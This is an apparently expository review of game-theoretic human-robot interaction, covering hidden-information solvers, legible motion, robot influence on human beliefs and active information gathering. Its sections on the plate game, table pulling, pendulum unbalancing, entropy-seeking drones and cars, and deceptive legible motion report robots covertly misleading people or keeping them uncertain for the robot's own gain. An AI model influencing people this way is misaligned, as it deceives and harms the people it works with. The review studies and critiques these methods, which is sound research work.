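Until the critical time of 0.5, player 2 loses more from not knowing where to go than player 1 loses from not going to the target. After that, player 1 loses more. If the effort costs were swapped, player 1 would gain 0.30 by never revealing the target. So, at least in this game, a private destination is worth hiding for longer if its owner has a higher effort cost than the opponent.

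### Solvers for games with one informed player

Hexner's game has an exact solution, but most games of this kind need a numerical one, which is hard to compute because there are so many possible actions. If each player chooses among $U$ actions at each of $K$ steps, the game tree has about $U^{2K}$ branches, and $U$ is infinite when the action is a continuous quantity such as a vehicle's acceleration.

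Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use Aumann and Maschler's geometry to shrink this tree in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* ("2p0s" means two-player zero-sum). At each step, their solver computes, for each possible belief, the payoff if player 1 reveals nothing. Player 1 now minimises the payoff, so it wants the largest convex function below this payoff instead of the smallest concave function above it. With $I$ types, any point on that convex function is a mixture of at most $I$ beliefs, and each belief needs only one action. So player 1 never has to randomise over more than $I$ actions, and a similar argument gives $I+1$ for player 2. With two types and ten steps, player 1's tree has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, however many accelerations are possible.

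Their largest example is an American football play with 11 players on each side. The attacking team privately chooses between a run through the middle and a pass, and each of the 22 players can accelerate in any direction. Even if each component of acceleration is limited to ten values, the ordinary game tree would have about $10^{440}$ branches. The solver took 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the attackers conceal the play for 0.5 seconds, which Ghimire and colleagues compare with a coach's estimate of about one second. The two times are of the same order of magnitude, but no people played against the strategies, so the comparison is only a rough check.

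The solution requires player 1 to control the public belief exactly. If the movements are partly random, the same calculation gives only a lower bound on player 1's cost. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) deals with disturbances by solving the rest of the game again at every step, which requires a much faster method.

The method restricts the problem to linear-quadratic games and separates signalling from steering. It fixes the probability of each signal and solves every branch of the tree directly with matrix equations. It then differentiates through these equations to improve the signalling probabilities, and repeats.

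| Problem, with ten time steps | Solver | Time |
|---|---|---|
| **Hexner's game, for all positions and beliefs** | 2025 | 27.6 hours, or 10.9 with a method that alternates between coarse and fine time steps |
| **Hexner's game, from one starting point** | 2025 | 5 minutes |
| **Football play, from one starting point** | 2025 | 30 minutes |
| **Hexner's game, from one starting point** | 2026 | Under 1 minute |
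| **Drone landing, solved again during play** | 2026 | 0.07 seconds per step on average |

In the drone problem, a drone heads for one of two landing zones while evading an adversary whose velocity is subject to random disturbances. Only the drone knows which zone is its target. Over 1,600 runs, solving the game again at each step lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.088 to 0.123), with a standard deviation of 0.366. The average benefit is therefore well established, but it is small compared with the variation between runs.

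Neither method works equally well for both sides. The 2026 method computes only the informed player's strategy, so the drone's opponent would still need the slower calculation. The 2025 solver was fast on single games, but its approximate solution for all positions had some error. In Hexner's game, it revealed the target at 0.60 seconds on average, when the exact answer was 0.5 seconds.

### When interests partly agree

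Most encounters between people and robots aren't zero-sum, and in such games a hint can help both players. In one of Tomala's examples, a sender knows which of two equally likely situations holds and sends a message, which doesn't itself affect payoffs, to a receiver who chooses among five actions. A receiver who is certain of the situation picks an extreme action that is very good for the receiver but only slightly good for the sender, while one who is 75% sure picks a more moderate action that the sender prefers.

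| What the message reveals | Sender's expected payoff | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 5 |
| **Enough to move the belief to 1/4 or 3/4** | 3 | 6 |
| **Everything** | 1 | 10 |

All three rows are equilibria. The hint is credible because the sender gets 3 from either message in either situation, and so has no reason to lie. Both players prefer the hint to silence, but the receiver would prefer to know everything.

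A sender can't always arrange this. In another of Tomala's examples, the sender wants the receiver to take the same risky action whichever situation holds. Any message that persuaded the receiver would be worth sending in both situations, so in equilibrium the receiver learns nothing.

### When partners should keep quiet

If the person and the robot share a reward, accurate information itself can't hurt them, because they could always ignore it. Hiding something can be optimal only if revealing it takes time or effort, or if the person would misread the signal. The robots that Sagheb and colleagues study can reveal their type only by how they move, so revealing it may mean moving away from the goal.

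In the line example from the section on solving these games, the pair starts at 0.6. The computed policy sends both types of robot left to the near block, worth 1. If one move revealed the robot's type, the pair could expect 1.2 by first testing whether they could reach the far block, worth 2.

The difference comes from how the simulated person learns. In the published run, the person's belief that the robot is capable falls from 0.2 to 0 as the robot moves left. But both types of robot move left under this policy, so Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.2. In later simulations, Sagheb and colleagues use a person whose belief moves by a fixed amount after each action, and such a rule would explain the fall. With a Bayesian person, the pair could test the robot without losing reward, because they would still have time to return to the near block. The expected reward would be $1 + b$, where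 $b$ is the person's prior belief that the robot is capable, so hiding the type would never be optimal from this starting point unless the person was already certain that the robot couldn't move right.

A robot may also have reason to hide its type when there is too little time to recover from a failed test, even if the person learns quickly. Suppose the pair starts at 0.9 and has only four steps, and the person can move 0.2 per step and the robot 0.1. To reach the far block at position 2, both have to move right from the beginning. If the robot is confused, the first step takes them to 1.0, and they can cover at most 0.9 in the remaining three, so they miss both blocks. Testing the robot is now worth $2b$, while going left is worth a certain 1. Even a perfectly Bayesian person should therefore go left if $b$ is below 1/2, and a capable robot should go along with it.

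Broader simulations by Sagheb and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers computed the optimal policy from every starting position and prior, both on the line and for a robot arm with three goals, and counted how often it hid the robot's type. It did so less often as interactions got longer and as the person learned faster, and more often when the person forgot everything after each step. In short interactions, the optimal policy sometimes hid the type even from an ideal Bayesian learner.

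As the end of the game approaches, revealing an objective becomes safer with an opponent but less useful with a partner. In Aumann and Maschler's games, a player can reveal everything in the last round because the opponent has no time left to use the information. A partner would have no time to use it either, so a player has no reason to give up reward to signal an objective that late.

### Two studies with people

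Sagheb and colleagues then tested opaque and transparent robots with 43 people across two studies. The opaque robot followed the model's optimal policy, which hid its type. The transparent robot received an extra reward for actions that revealed its type. In one study, held online, people shared control of a simulated car for three steps while passing, turning or parking. In the other, they took turns with a real robot arm building six-block towers.

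| | Online driving | Block towers |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 30 | 13 |
| **Team reward** | Higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.05) | Higher with the opaque robot (p < 0.001) |
| **Robot's type correctly identified** | Not reported | 48% with the opaque robot, 75% with the transparent one |
| **Preference between robots** | No significant difference (p = 0.29) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) |

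In the driving study, the opaque robot had a significant advantage in passing and turning, but Sagheb and colleagues report none for parking. The overall test treats 180 pairs of drives as independent even though they came from only 30 people, so it probably overstates the evidence.

The tower study has a larger effect, but its scoring favours a predictable robot. The team gained 0.5 when the person and the robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 when they didn't, while a taller block added only 0.1. The opaque robot chose the same blocks whatever its type, so people could match it without knowing what it was capable of. The transparent robot's choices depended on its type, so people lost points for mismatches while they were still working out which type it was. A task that gave more points for tall blocks could favour the transparent robot.

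Both studies also compare a robot that maximises the team's reward with one that partly pursues something else. They show that people can do well with an optimal policy that happens to be opaque, and that revealing a type whether or not this helps the team can be harmful. They don't test a robot that reveals its type only when this helps the team. In every case the type was a capability, so no participant had to infer a robot's private preferences, though the same reasoning should apply to them.

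### The case for legible motion

*Legible* motion makes a robot's goal clear early. It differs from *predictable* motion, which is what people would expect from a robot whose goal they already know. Suppose a robot arm is about to reach for one of two cups, each 4 decimetres ahead and 3 to the side, one on the left and one on the right. A Boltzmann-style observer who expects short paths judges each cup $G$ by how much of a detour the movement so far would be:

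$$P(G \mid \text{path to } q) \propto P(G)\,\exp\Big(-\beta\,\big[\ell(q) + d(q,G) - d(s,G)\big]\Big),$$

where $s$ is the starting point, $\ell(q)$ is the distance travelled to the current point $q$, and $d$ is the straight-line distance.

Both cups are 5 decimetres from the start. If the arm moves 1 decimetre straight towards the right-hand cup, that cup is 4 away and the other 4.82. With even priors and $\beta = 1$ per decimetre, the observer's belief in the right-hand cup rises to 0.69. If the arm instead moves 1 decimetre directly to the right, the distances are 4.47 and 5.66, and the belief rises to 0.77. The exaggerated path is about 9% longer in total. (An arm could also exaggerate towards the wrong cup, which is how a deceptive robot would use the same model.)

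The extra distance is worthwhile if it lets the person start on the other cup sooner. Sagheb and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which human-robot teams performed better when the robot made its intentions clear, along with work showing that exaggerated motion can convey a robot's goal or its inability to do a task. Their own tower study supports part of this case, since people identified the transparent robot's type much more often than chance, although transparency also had drawbacks for the team.

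Signalling also seemed to help Soltanian and Zhang's simulated cars, which had fewer collisions when they signalled. At a crossing, each car can use information about the other immediately, and a misunderstanding can cause a crash. In the tower task, by contrast, knowing that the robot could lift large blocks was much less useful than knowing which block it would pick next.

A robot with an accurate model of how people learn wouldn't need a separate reward for legibility. Its planner would already account for the benefit of being understood and reveal the robot's goal whenever that helped the team. A fixed bonus is simpler, but its size has to suit the task, and the transparent robots in both user studies show the problems a poorly sized bonus can cause. If a light or a short message can convey the same information, the robot may not need to exaggerate its movements.

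## Can a robot profit from what a person wrongly believes about it?

The cooperative robots in the last section sometimes hid their abilities, but only when this helped the whole team. A robot with its own reward can gain from a person's mistaken belief even if the person is worse off. In the plate game, a robot that can carry two plates brings one, and the person takes over the work. Losey and Sadigh's planner only maximised the robot's reward, given a model of how a trusting person learns; they did not program the robot to mislead anyone.

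A trusting person expects the robot to act as it would if $\theta_R$ were common knowledge, so the planner can predict what the person will conclude from any action and how they will then respond. The robot can therefore change the person's belief just as it can change the number of plates on the table. An action that wastes some effort now can be the best choice if it leaves the person willing to do more later. The reward does not depend on whether the belief is true, so the planner does not favor true beliefs over false ones for their own sake.

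Losey and Sadigh compare this to an *underactuated* machine, which has fewer motors than moving parts. A motor that drives only a cart can still balance a pole on top of it, because moving the cart also moves the pole. Similarly, the robot can't control the person directly, but it can change the belief that determines what the person does.

### Pulling a table the wrong way

In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a person and a robot have ten seconds to push a table to a goal one metre away. Both want it to end at rest at the goal, and both dislike pushing. Their costs are

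$$J_R = \lVert x_T \rVert^2 + \theta_R\,\Delta \sum_t u_{R,t}^2, \qquad J_H = \lVert x_T \rVert^2 + \theta_H\,\Delta \sum_t u_{H,t}^2,$$

where $x_T$ is the table's final position and velocity relative to the goal, $u$ is force, and $\Delta$ is the half-second length of a step.

The robot's parameter averages 5 and the person's averages 1. The robot knows both. The person doesn't know $\theta_R$ and starts with an estimate $\hat\theta_R$ of about 0.1, so they expect the robot to be much more willing to push than it is. If both players fixed their forces in advance, each would push in inverse proportion to its own parameter. A robot with $\theta_R = 0.1$ would supply ten elevenths of the force, and one with $\theta_R = 5$ would supply only a sixth.

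The person corrects the estimate by gradient descent on the gap between the force they expected and the force they saw:

$$\hat\theta_R \leftarrow \hat\theta_R - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \big|\, \sigma_R^{N}(x;\theta) - u_R \,\big|.$$

Here $\sigma_R^{N}(x;\theta)$ is the force that a robot with parameter $\theta$ would apply if the person knew $\theta$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. (The published formula has a plus sign, but descent requires a minus.) If the robot pushes less than expected, the person's estimate of $\theta$ rises and the person pushes harder.

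Robots with the fully informed and teachable models always pushed the table towards the goal. The robot with the trusting model first pulled it away from the goal. This raised the person's estimate further than weak pushing did, and the person took over. The learning rule helps explain why the robot pulled instead of waiting. Because the rule uses the absolute error, doing nothing changes the estimate as much in that step as a hard backward pull. But the pull leaves the table further from the goal, where the expected force depends more strongly on $\theta$, so later changes to the estimate are larger.

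This robot used more total effort than the other two, but its cost was lower at every learning rate tested because the table ended closer to the goal. The person's cost was lower too. People who learned faster needed less persuading, so the robot used a smaller share of its effort to pull backwards.

Losey and Sadigh describe the person as misled, because the robot's pull makes it seem to have no interest in the goal. But the person's first estimate was about fifty times too low, so raising it initially made it more accurate. This correction probably explains much of the shared benefit, since a person who expects the robot to do nearly all the work will push too little.

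The pull is useful only if the person learns from it. When the robot wrongly assumed that a simulated person was learning, it could do worse than both of the simpler robots, because it had moved the table the wrong way without teaching the person anything. The losses were smaller when it assumed the person learned quickly, because it then pulled less. Losey and Sadigh therefore recommend that a robot unsure of the person's trust start by assuming a high learning rate.

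### Unbalancing a pendulum

Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea with ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to move a cart and keep a simulated pendulum upright on it. A virtual robot also applied forces. Each volunteer completed five trials with a robot that always tried to right the pendulum and five with one that first pushed it off balance. The robot's stated aims were to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person more involved.

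Both robots followed rules instead of solving a game. The first used $u_R = -\mathrm{sign}(\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the pendulum's angle from vertical, and the second used $u_R = \mathrm{sign}(\phi)$ at the start of the task. The researchers wrote the second rule by hand, inspired by the trusting model, so the study tests how people react to this kind of behaviour but not whether a planner would choose it.

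With the unbalancing robot, participants controlled the cart more of the time (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time (p < 0.05). They also rated both robots on a 7-point scale.

| Average rating | Balancing robot | Unbalancing robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The robot's objective was clear** | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
| **The robot wanted the pendulum upright** | 5.60 | 3.45 | < 0.001 |
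| **I adapted to the robot** | 3.75 | 5.10 | < 0.01 |

Participants were about as confident that they understood the unbalancing robot, but much less inclined to think that it wanted the pendulum upright. Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled them. However, the rating of what the robot wanted also includes a question about whether its objective differed from the participant's. The objectives did differ, since the robot's was for the participant to do more, so part of the drop in that rating may reflect a correct belief.

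Another, simpler possible explanation for the extra effort is that a pendulum needs more correction just after someone pushes it off balance, whatever the person believes about the robot.

### Does the influence last?

A person who meets the same robot every day has many chances to notice what it is doing. Sagheb and colleagues first measured how well a standard planner works over repeated encounters. An automated car tried to slow the other driver down, treating each encounter as a separate game in which the car was the leader. Online, 45 people chose whether to yield or pass, and another ten drove in a simulator. Each person had 36 encounters.

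By the end, the online participants passed the car more often on the highway and at the intersection. They had rarely yielded at the roundabout even at the start. The drivers in the simulator got further along the road in all three settings. They had practised until they scored at expert level beforehand, so general improvement at driving is a less likely explanation.

Sagheb and colleagues plan for such changes using the hidden strategy $z$ and the slower variable $\phi$ introduced earlier. The person acts according to $u_H = \pi_H(x,z)$. A driver who at first becomes defensive whenever the car merges may start speeding up instead after enough merges. They model this shift as a change in $\phi$. The robot can see the road but not $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a belief about both and plans across the whole series of encounters.

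For a study with a drone, they simplified this model so that the drone could react in real time. Here $z$ is the person's reward function and $\phi$ is the person's belief about the drone's. The drone maximises

$$R_R + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\phi_{t+1}),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. It therefore benefits from leaving the person unsure what it is trying to do. In practice, the drone switched at random between yielding only to people who were very close and yielding from further away.

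Eleven people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path, 25 times with this planner and 25 times with the standard one. With the standard planner, the drone spent significantly more time backing away from them (p < 0.001). That test uses more than 300 paired measurements from only 11 people, so it probably overstates the evidence. The drone with the standard planner backed away only slightly more in the last eight crossings than in the first eight (p = 0.09), which is not clear evidence that it lost influence over time.

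In the driving study, which was larger, 20 people each met an automated car 180 times, 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection for each of three planners. One was the standard planner, one added random noise to the standard planner's actions, and one used a nearly exact solution of the long-term model. All three slowed drivers down at first. Over the whole study, drivers made less progress against the long-term planner than against either of the others (p < 0.001 in both settings). The long-term planner also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy planner on the highway.

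Participants found the long-term planner harder to predict than both alternatives, including the noisy one. Noise made individual movements less regular, but participants could evidently still learn the plan behind them.

The car in this study was rewarded only for slowing the driver down and avoiding collisions, and its collision penalty was a tenth of the one in the participants' score. A smaller penalty than the driver's gives the car an advantage at a crossing, whatever the driver believes. All three planners had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the differences between them, but a car with a larger collision penalty might have less influence on the driver.

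### Trading influence against trust

Keeping people uncertain about a robot may also make them distrust it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that weighs keeping a driver uncertain against keeping their trust when an automated car repeatedly merges into their lane. In the model, $\phi$ runs from 0, if the driver sees the car as assertive, to 1, if the driver expects it to yield. The strategy $z$ is the weight the driver currently gives to progress and to safety. Drivers who expect the car to yield drive more aggressively.

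The car tracks both with a *particle filter*, which represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses. There are 20 guesses at $\phi$, and each has its own 50 guesses at $z$. The guesses at $\phi$ drift slowly. At each step, $z$ moves halfway towards the strategy $\bar z$ that $\phi$ would suggest, with some random variation $\varepsilon$:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.5\,\big(\bar z(\phi_{t+1}) - z_t\big) + \varepsilon_t.$$

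The filter reweights the guesses at $z$ by how well they explain the driver's last five actions, using a Boltzmann likelihood. For $\phi$, the driver's view of the car, it also uses the car's own recent driving, such as how quickly it closed in on the other lane, because the driver has been watching this. The filter updates $\phi$ more slowly than $z$, so the car can react to a sudden burst of aggression without immediately revising its estimate of the driver's view of it.

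The planner then minimises a weighted sum of two costs,

$$C = w\,C_{\text{influence}} + (1-w)\,C_{\text{trust}},$$

$$C_{\text{influence}} = 0.8\,\big(1-\mathcal{H}(\phi)\big)^2 + 0.2\,\phi^2, \qquad C_{\text{trust}} = 0.9\,\mathcal{H}(\phi)^2 + 0.1\,(1-\phi)^2.$$

The car considers only influence at $w = 1$ and only trust at $w = 0$. The costs below are for three values of $\phi$, with entropy measured in bits.

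| Driver's view of the car | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Probably won't yield (φ = 0.1)** | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| **Could do either (φ = 0.5)** | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| **Probably will yield (φ = 0.9)** | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The influence cost is low when the driver can't tell what the car will do, which is when the trust cost is highest. "Trust" in this formula therefore means little more than predictability. A separate constraint rules out trajectories that are too likely to cause a collision or spoil the merge.

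Mun and colleagues tested both extremes and an adaptive version that switches between them. The adaptive version uses the influence setting if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if $\phi$ is above 0.7. Otherwise it uses the trust setting. They measured success by how far the other driver got, since a driver who yields makes less progress. In simulation, drivers progressed 1,958 units against the trust version and 1,534 against the influence version. They got about as far against a predictably assertive car (1,963) as against the trust version, which suggests that drivers yielded because they were uncertain. But the researchers programmed the drivers to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when sure, so the result partly follows from that assumption.

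Thirty people then drove against each version for 20 merges. They made significantly less progress against the adaptive version than against the trust version (p < 0.01), and about the same progress against the adaptive and influence versions (p = 0.81). Their median ratings on a 7-point scale were as follows.

| | Trust version | Adaptive version | Influence version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the car to behave safely** | 5 | 3 | 2 |
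| **Felt comfortable** | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| **Felt tense or uneasy** | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive version earned significantly more trust than the influence version (p = 0.013), but its rating of 3 is still below the middle of the scale. Switching therefore reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent it. People found the adaptive version just as unsettling as the influence version.

### Announcing the odds in advance

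Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) say in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* that unpredictability can be criticized as "strategic dishonesty". They propose instead that the car publicly commit to a rule for how often it will signal. This splits beliefs in the same way as the better-to-hint game, except that the driver knows the rule because the car has announced it.

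In their example, the car intends to go with probability 0.2 and otherwise to stop, and it can nudge forward as a signal. The driver can drive on, which is worth 1 if the car stops and −3 if it goes, or wait until the way is clear, which is worth −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. Waiting is better for her only if the car goes with probability above 0.4, so without a signal she drives on. The car announces that it will always nudge when it intends to go, and sometimes when it intends to stop.

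A driver may not fully believe the announcement. Peng and colleagues give her a trust level $\tau$ and average her prior with what Bayes' rule would tell her:

$$P_\tau(\text{go} \mid \text{nudge}) = (1-\tau)\,P(\text{go}) + \tau\,P(\text{go} \mid \text{nudge}).$$

If $\tau$ is below 0.25, no signal can make the driver wait. If $\tau$ is 0.6, the car can nudge in up to 22% of the cases where it intends to stop, and the driver will still wait whenever it nudges. The tests used only simulated drivers, who waited in 38% of encounters, compared with the 20% expected if the car nudged only when it was about to go. A car that wrongly assumed complete trust nudged too gently, and about 20% of its encounters ended in a collision.

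The announced odds are accurate, but almost half of the nudges come from a car that is about to stop. With these payoffs, the driver averages 0.45 under the announced rule, compared with 0.2 if she gets no signal and always drives on, and 0.8 if the signal is completely truthful, so that a nudge always means the car will go.

### Does the person gain too?

Researchers who defend influence often argue that it can help the person. Losey and Sadigh give the example of rehabilitation, where patients can come to rely too much on a robot's help. There is good evidence of this problem. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, describes "slacking", in which patients automatically reduce their effort when a robot keeps their errors small. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early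 walking robot that did not address slacking, and in the other the robot moved patients' wrists for them. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more improved less, although this is a correlation.

A therapy robot has good reason to make patients work harder, but it can do so without misleading them. Reinkensmeyer's approach is to give patients only as much help as they need, and a therapist can explain this to them openly.

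Distorted feedback is a harder case. In *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation*, Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky (2007) describe earlier work in which a screen showed patients moving less than they were, by an amount too small to notice. Patients with strokes and brain injuries moved further and pushed harder without feeling that they were trying harder, and some of the gains lasted. The patient's mistake is part of the treatment. But patients could agree beforehand to a therapy that may distort what they see, whereas the person in the plate game has not agreed to anything.

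Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's behaviour influential if it changes what the person does and increases the robot's own expected reward. The person's reward isn't part of the definition, so the term covers a car that calms a reckless driver as well as one that forces its way in.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The robot in the plate game has an incentive, because changing the person's belief increases its reward. It has intent in their limited sense, since it plans the action for that effect. The influence is covert because a trusting person, by definition, doesn't suspect it. (The pendulum robot did no planning, so any intent there belonged to its designers.)

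One test of harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss is whether the person would have been better off if the robot had not taken the action. By this test, the robot harms the trusting person in the plate game, who ends with 2 instead of 4 so that the robot can gain 0.4. A rational person who understands the robot's motives avoids this harm and gets 4, but only when most robots are willing to carry.

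The person gains in the table simulation because both players lose if the table stops short of the goal. In the plate game, the robot would have done all the work anyway, so persuading the person to help only shifts work from the robot to the person. Both players wanted plates on the table in that game too, so a shared goal is not enough to make influence harmless. The table simulation also doesn't include a robot that tells the person its $\theta_R$ at the start. As with the nudging car, the person might gain compared with a robot that explains nothing but lose compared with an honest one.

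People seem to care who benefits. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, asked 498 people to judge one of three stories about robots. In one story, which closely resembles the plate game, a robot helping to carry a couch complains that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything, and its co-worker asks someone else to take over. Of the 166 people who read this story, 92 called the robot deceptive, and their average approval was −39 on a scale from −100 to 100. In another story, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband will be home soon. Readers found this robot about equally deceptive, but their average approval was +23, and many justified the lie as sparing her pain. The stories also differ in other ways, and in both the robot misleads with words instead of movements.

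Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could hide the incentive by having a system plan as though its actions had no effect on certain parts of a person's state. The fully informed model already does this. A robot that uses it never pulls the table backwards, but in the table simulation it left both players with higher costs. A less drastic option is to penalise the gap between the person's belief and the robot's true parameter, as Soltanian and Zhang did for their signalling cars. The robot could still correct a mistaken belief, but would lose reward by creating one.

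## When should a robot act in order to learn what a person wants?

An automated car that is unsure about another driver can hold back and watch, as in the section on solving these games. It can also edge forward and see whether the driver brakes. Edging forward has drawbacks, but the driver's response may show the car what type of driver it is facing before it has to commit.

Suppose the southern car at the crossing is automated and assigns probability 0.6 to the western driver being cautious. If the car has to choose now, easing off is worth 4.4 and driving on is worth 4.2. Suppose also that a cautious driver brakes in response to a nudge with probability 0.9, and an ordinary driver with probability 0.2.

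| Response to the nudge | Probability | Belief in "cautious" afterwards | Better choice | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brakes** | 0.62 | 0.87 | Drive on | 6.10 |
| **Keeps going** | 0.38 | 0.16 | Ease off | 2.63 |

Before subtracting the cost of the nudge, the car can now expect 4.78, which is 0.38 more than without it. This difference is the *value of information*. If $b'$ is the belief after the response $u_H$, it equals

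$$\sum_{u_H} P(u_H \mid \text{nudge})\, \max_{u_R} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b'}\big[R_R(u_R;\theta)\big] \;-\; \max_{u_R} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\big[R_R(u_R;\theta)\big].$$

The nudge is worthwhile if it reduces the car's reward by less than 0.38. Information has no value if it can't change the decision. For example, a car that starts out 95% sure that the driver is cautious should drive on whether or not he brakes, so it gains nothing from a nudge.

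### Planners that never probe on purpose

A planner that estimates and replans, as described earlier, is *certainty-equivalent*, meaning that it treats its best estimate as the truth. It counts a nudge as a pure loss, so it learns only from what it would have observed anyway. A planner that averages over both types also calculates no benefit from a nudge if it assumes that its belief will stay at 0.6. A planner has to predict how its belief will change to find the value of a nudge.

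Control theorists call this problem *dual control*, because the same action moves the system and affects what the controller learns about it. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) say that an action has a dual control effect if it can change the remaining uncertainty about a hidden variable. This uncertainty could be the variance if the variable is a number, and it is the entropy of the belief if the variable is a category, such as a type of driver.

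One way to make a robot probe is to add a bonus for reducing entropy. Dragan writes the robot's problem as

$$\max_{\mathbf{u}_R}\; R_R\big(x,\mathbf{u}_R,\mathbf{u}_H;\hat\theta_H\big) + \lambda\,\Big(\mathcal{H}(b) - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(b')\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat\theta_H$ is the current estimate of the person's parameters and $\lambda$ is the weight on information. The difficulty is choosing $\lambda$. In the crossing example, the nudge lowers entropy by an average of 0.39 bits when the belief is 0.6, and by 0.09 bits when it is 0.95. If the nudge costs 0.3, it is worthwhile only in the first case. A car with $\lambda$ below about 0.8 doesn't nudge in either case, and one with $\lambda$ above about 3.4 nudges in both. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the right values of $\lambda$ would be too.

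The alternative is to plan over future beliefs:

$$V(x,b) = \max_{u_R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_R(x,u_R,u_H) + V(x',b') \,\big].$$

This formula contains no reward for learning, so a nudge is the best action only when the better decisions that follow it gain more reward than the nudge loses. Computing this plan, like other plans over beliefs, is intractable in most driving problems, which is why Dragan uses a bonus for learning instead.

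### Nudging a driver to see who is paying attention

*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) uses an early version of the bonus. Its automated car tries to find out whether a human driver is attentive or distracted. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from driving in a simulator, then lowered its weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car assumes that the driver will see its planned movements and respond in the best way for that driver's type. It then looks for movements that the two types would respond to differently, while a second term in its reward keeps it from colliding.

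The researchers did not program any particular probe. The planner found one in each of three situations.

| Situation | Probe | Expected response if attentive | What the car did if the driver was distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side by side on a highway** | Nudges into the driver's lane | Slows down or speeds up to avoid the car | Returned to its own lane |
| **In front of the driver** | Brakes | Slows down and keeps a distance | Braked less |
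| **Intersection** | Inches forward | Slows down and lets the car through | Stopped, then backed up |

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. The car estimated their attentiveness more accurately when it probed than when it only avoided collisions and watched, both when they were attentive and when they were distracted (p < 0.0001). With only eight people, the direction of the result is more informative than the p-value.

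The passive car kept out of the driver's way, so the study mainly shows that a driver's reactions to a car reveal more than driving with little interaction. It doesn't show that the probing car did better overall, and Sadigh and colleagues don't claim this. They also didn't test whether people accept being probed, and they note that a defensive driver might respond by becoming more aggressive. The car also may not have learned what drivers want. Someone looking at a phone may care about collisions as much as anyone else but not see the other car, so a low weight on collisions may predict her behaviour well without describing what she wants.

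### Planning over what the robot will learn

Hu and Fisac approximate the plan over future beliefs with a tree. Each branch follows one possible kind of driver and one possible response, and the planner updates the belief along the branch. It approximates the driver's behaviour with Gaussian distributions so that it can compute each update with a short formula. To keep the tree small enough to optimise, the branches stop splitting after a few steps, and the rest of the plan does not depend on learning more from the driver.

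In Hu and Fisac's main example, an automated car wants to overtake a driver who may prefer either lane and be more or less attentive to the car. They compared their planner with four others, including one with an information bonus and a certainty-equivalent one. They ran each planner at bolder and more cautious settings, with 100 simulated trials per setting. Their planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials even at its boldest setting. The bonus planner also had few collisions, but its driving costs were consistently higher, even though they had tuned the weight on its bonus.

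In one trial, the driver was willing to make room, and the car that planned over future beliefs overtook in 6 seconds. A car using the method of Peters and colleagues, which infers the equilibrium but does not probe, was still behind after 10 seconds because it never discovered that the driver would make room.

All the drivers were simulated with the same kind of game solver that the planner used to predict them. Planning each 0.2-second step took 0.48 seconds with one person nearby and about 4 seconds with three, so this version could not have controlled a moving car.

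### Leaving the person a revealing choice

A robot can learn what a person wants by doing useful work. Suppose a person is making either a salad or a stew. If the robot fetches the ingredients that both dishes need, including kale, the person soon has to put the kale in a bowl or a pan, which reveals the dish.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* calls such a situation a *critical decision point*. Let $\bar\pi_g$ be the robot's prediction of the person's next action under goal $g$, averaged over valid plans as described earlier. The robot scores a state by how much these predictions disagree:

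$$M(x,h) = \sum_{g < g'} D\big(\bar\pi_g(\cdot \mid x,h),\, \bar\pi_{g'}(\cdot \mid x,h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the history of actions and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. A state is a decision point if $M$ is above a threshold. With four equally distinct goals, $M$ counts six differing pairs if each goal calls for a different action, and three if only one goal stands out. The robot looks several moves ahead for a path that makes progress on the task and leads to high disagreement. (The published algorithm adds $M$ to a cost that the robot minimises, so its sign has to be reversed.) After the person acts, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, starting from equal probabilities.

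The cooking task has 30 recipes, and the person and the robot take turns. There are too many possible orders of steps to list, so the researchers trained a neural network on 300,000 action sequences to estimate the belief. It identified the right recipe for 84% of the sequences held back from training. The planner considers the five most likely actions at each turn and looks four moves ahead. It favours actions that suit many recipes and that should change the belief a lot.

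In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake.

| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| **Decision points, using the history of actions** | 0.7 |
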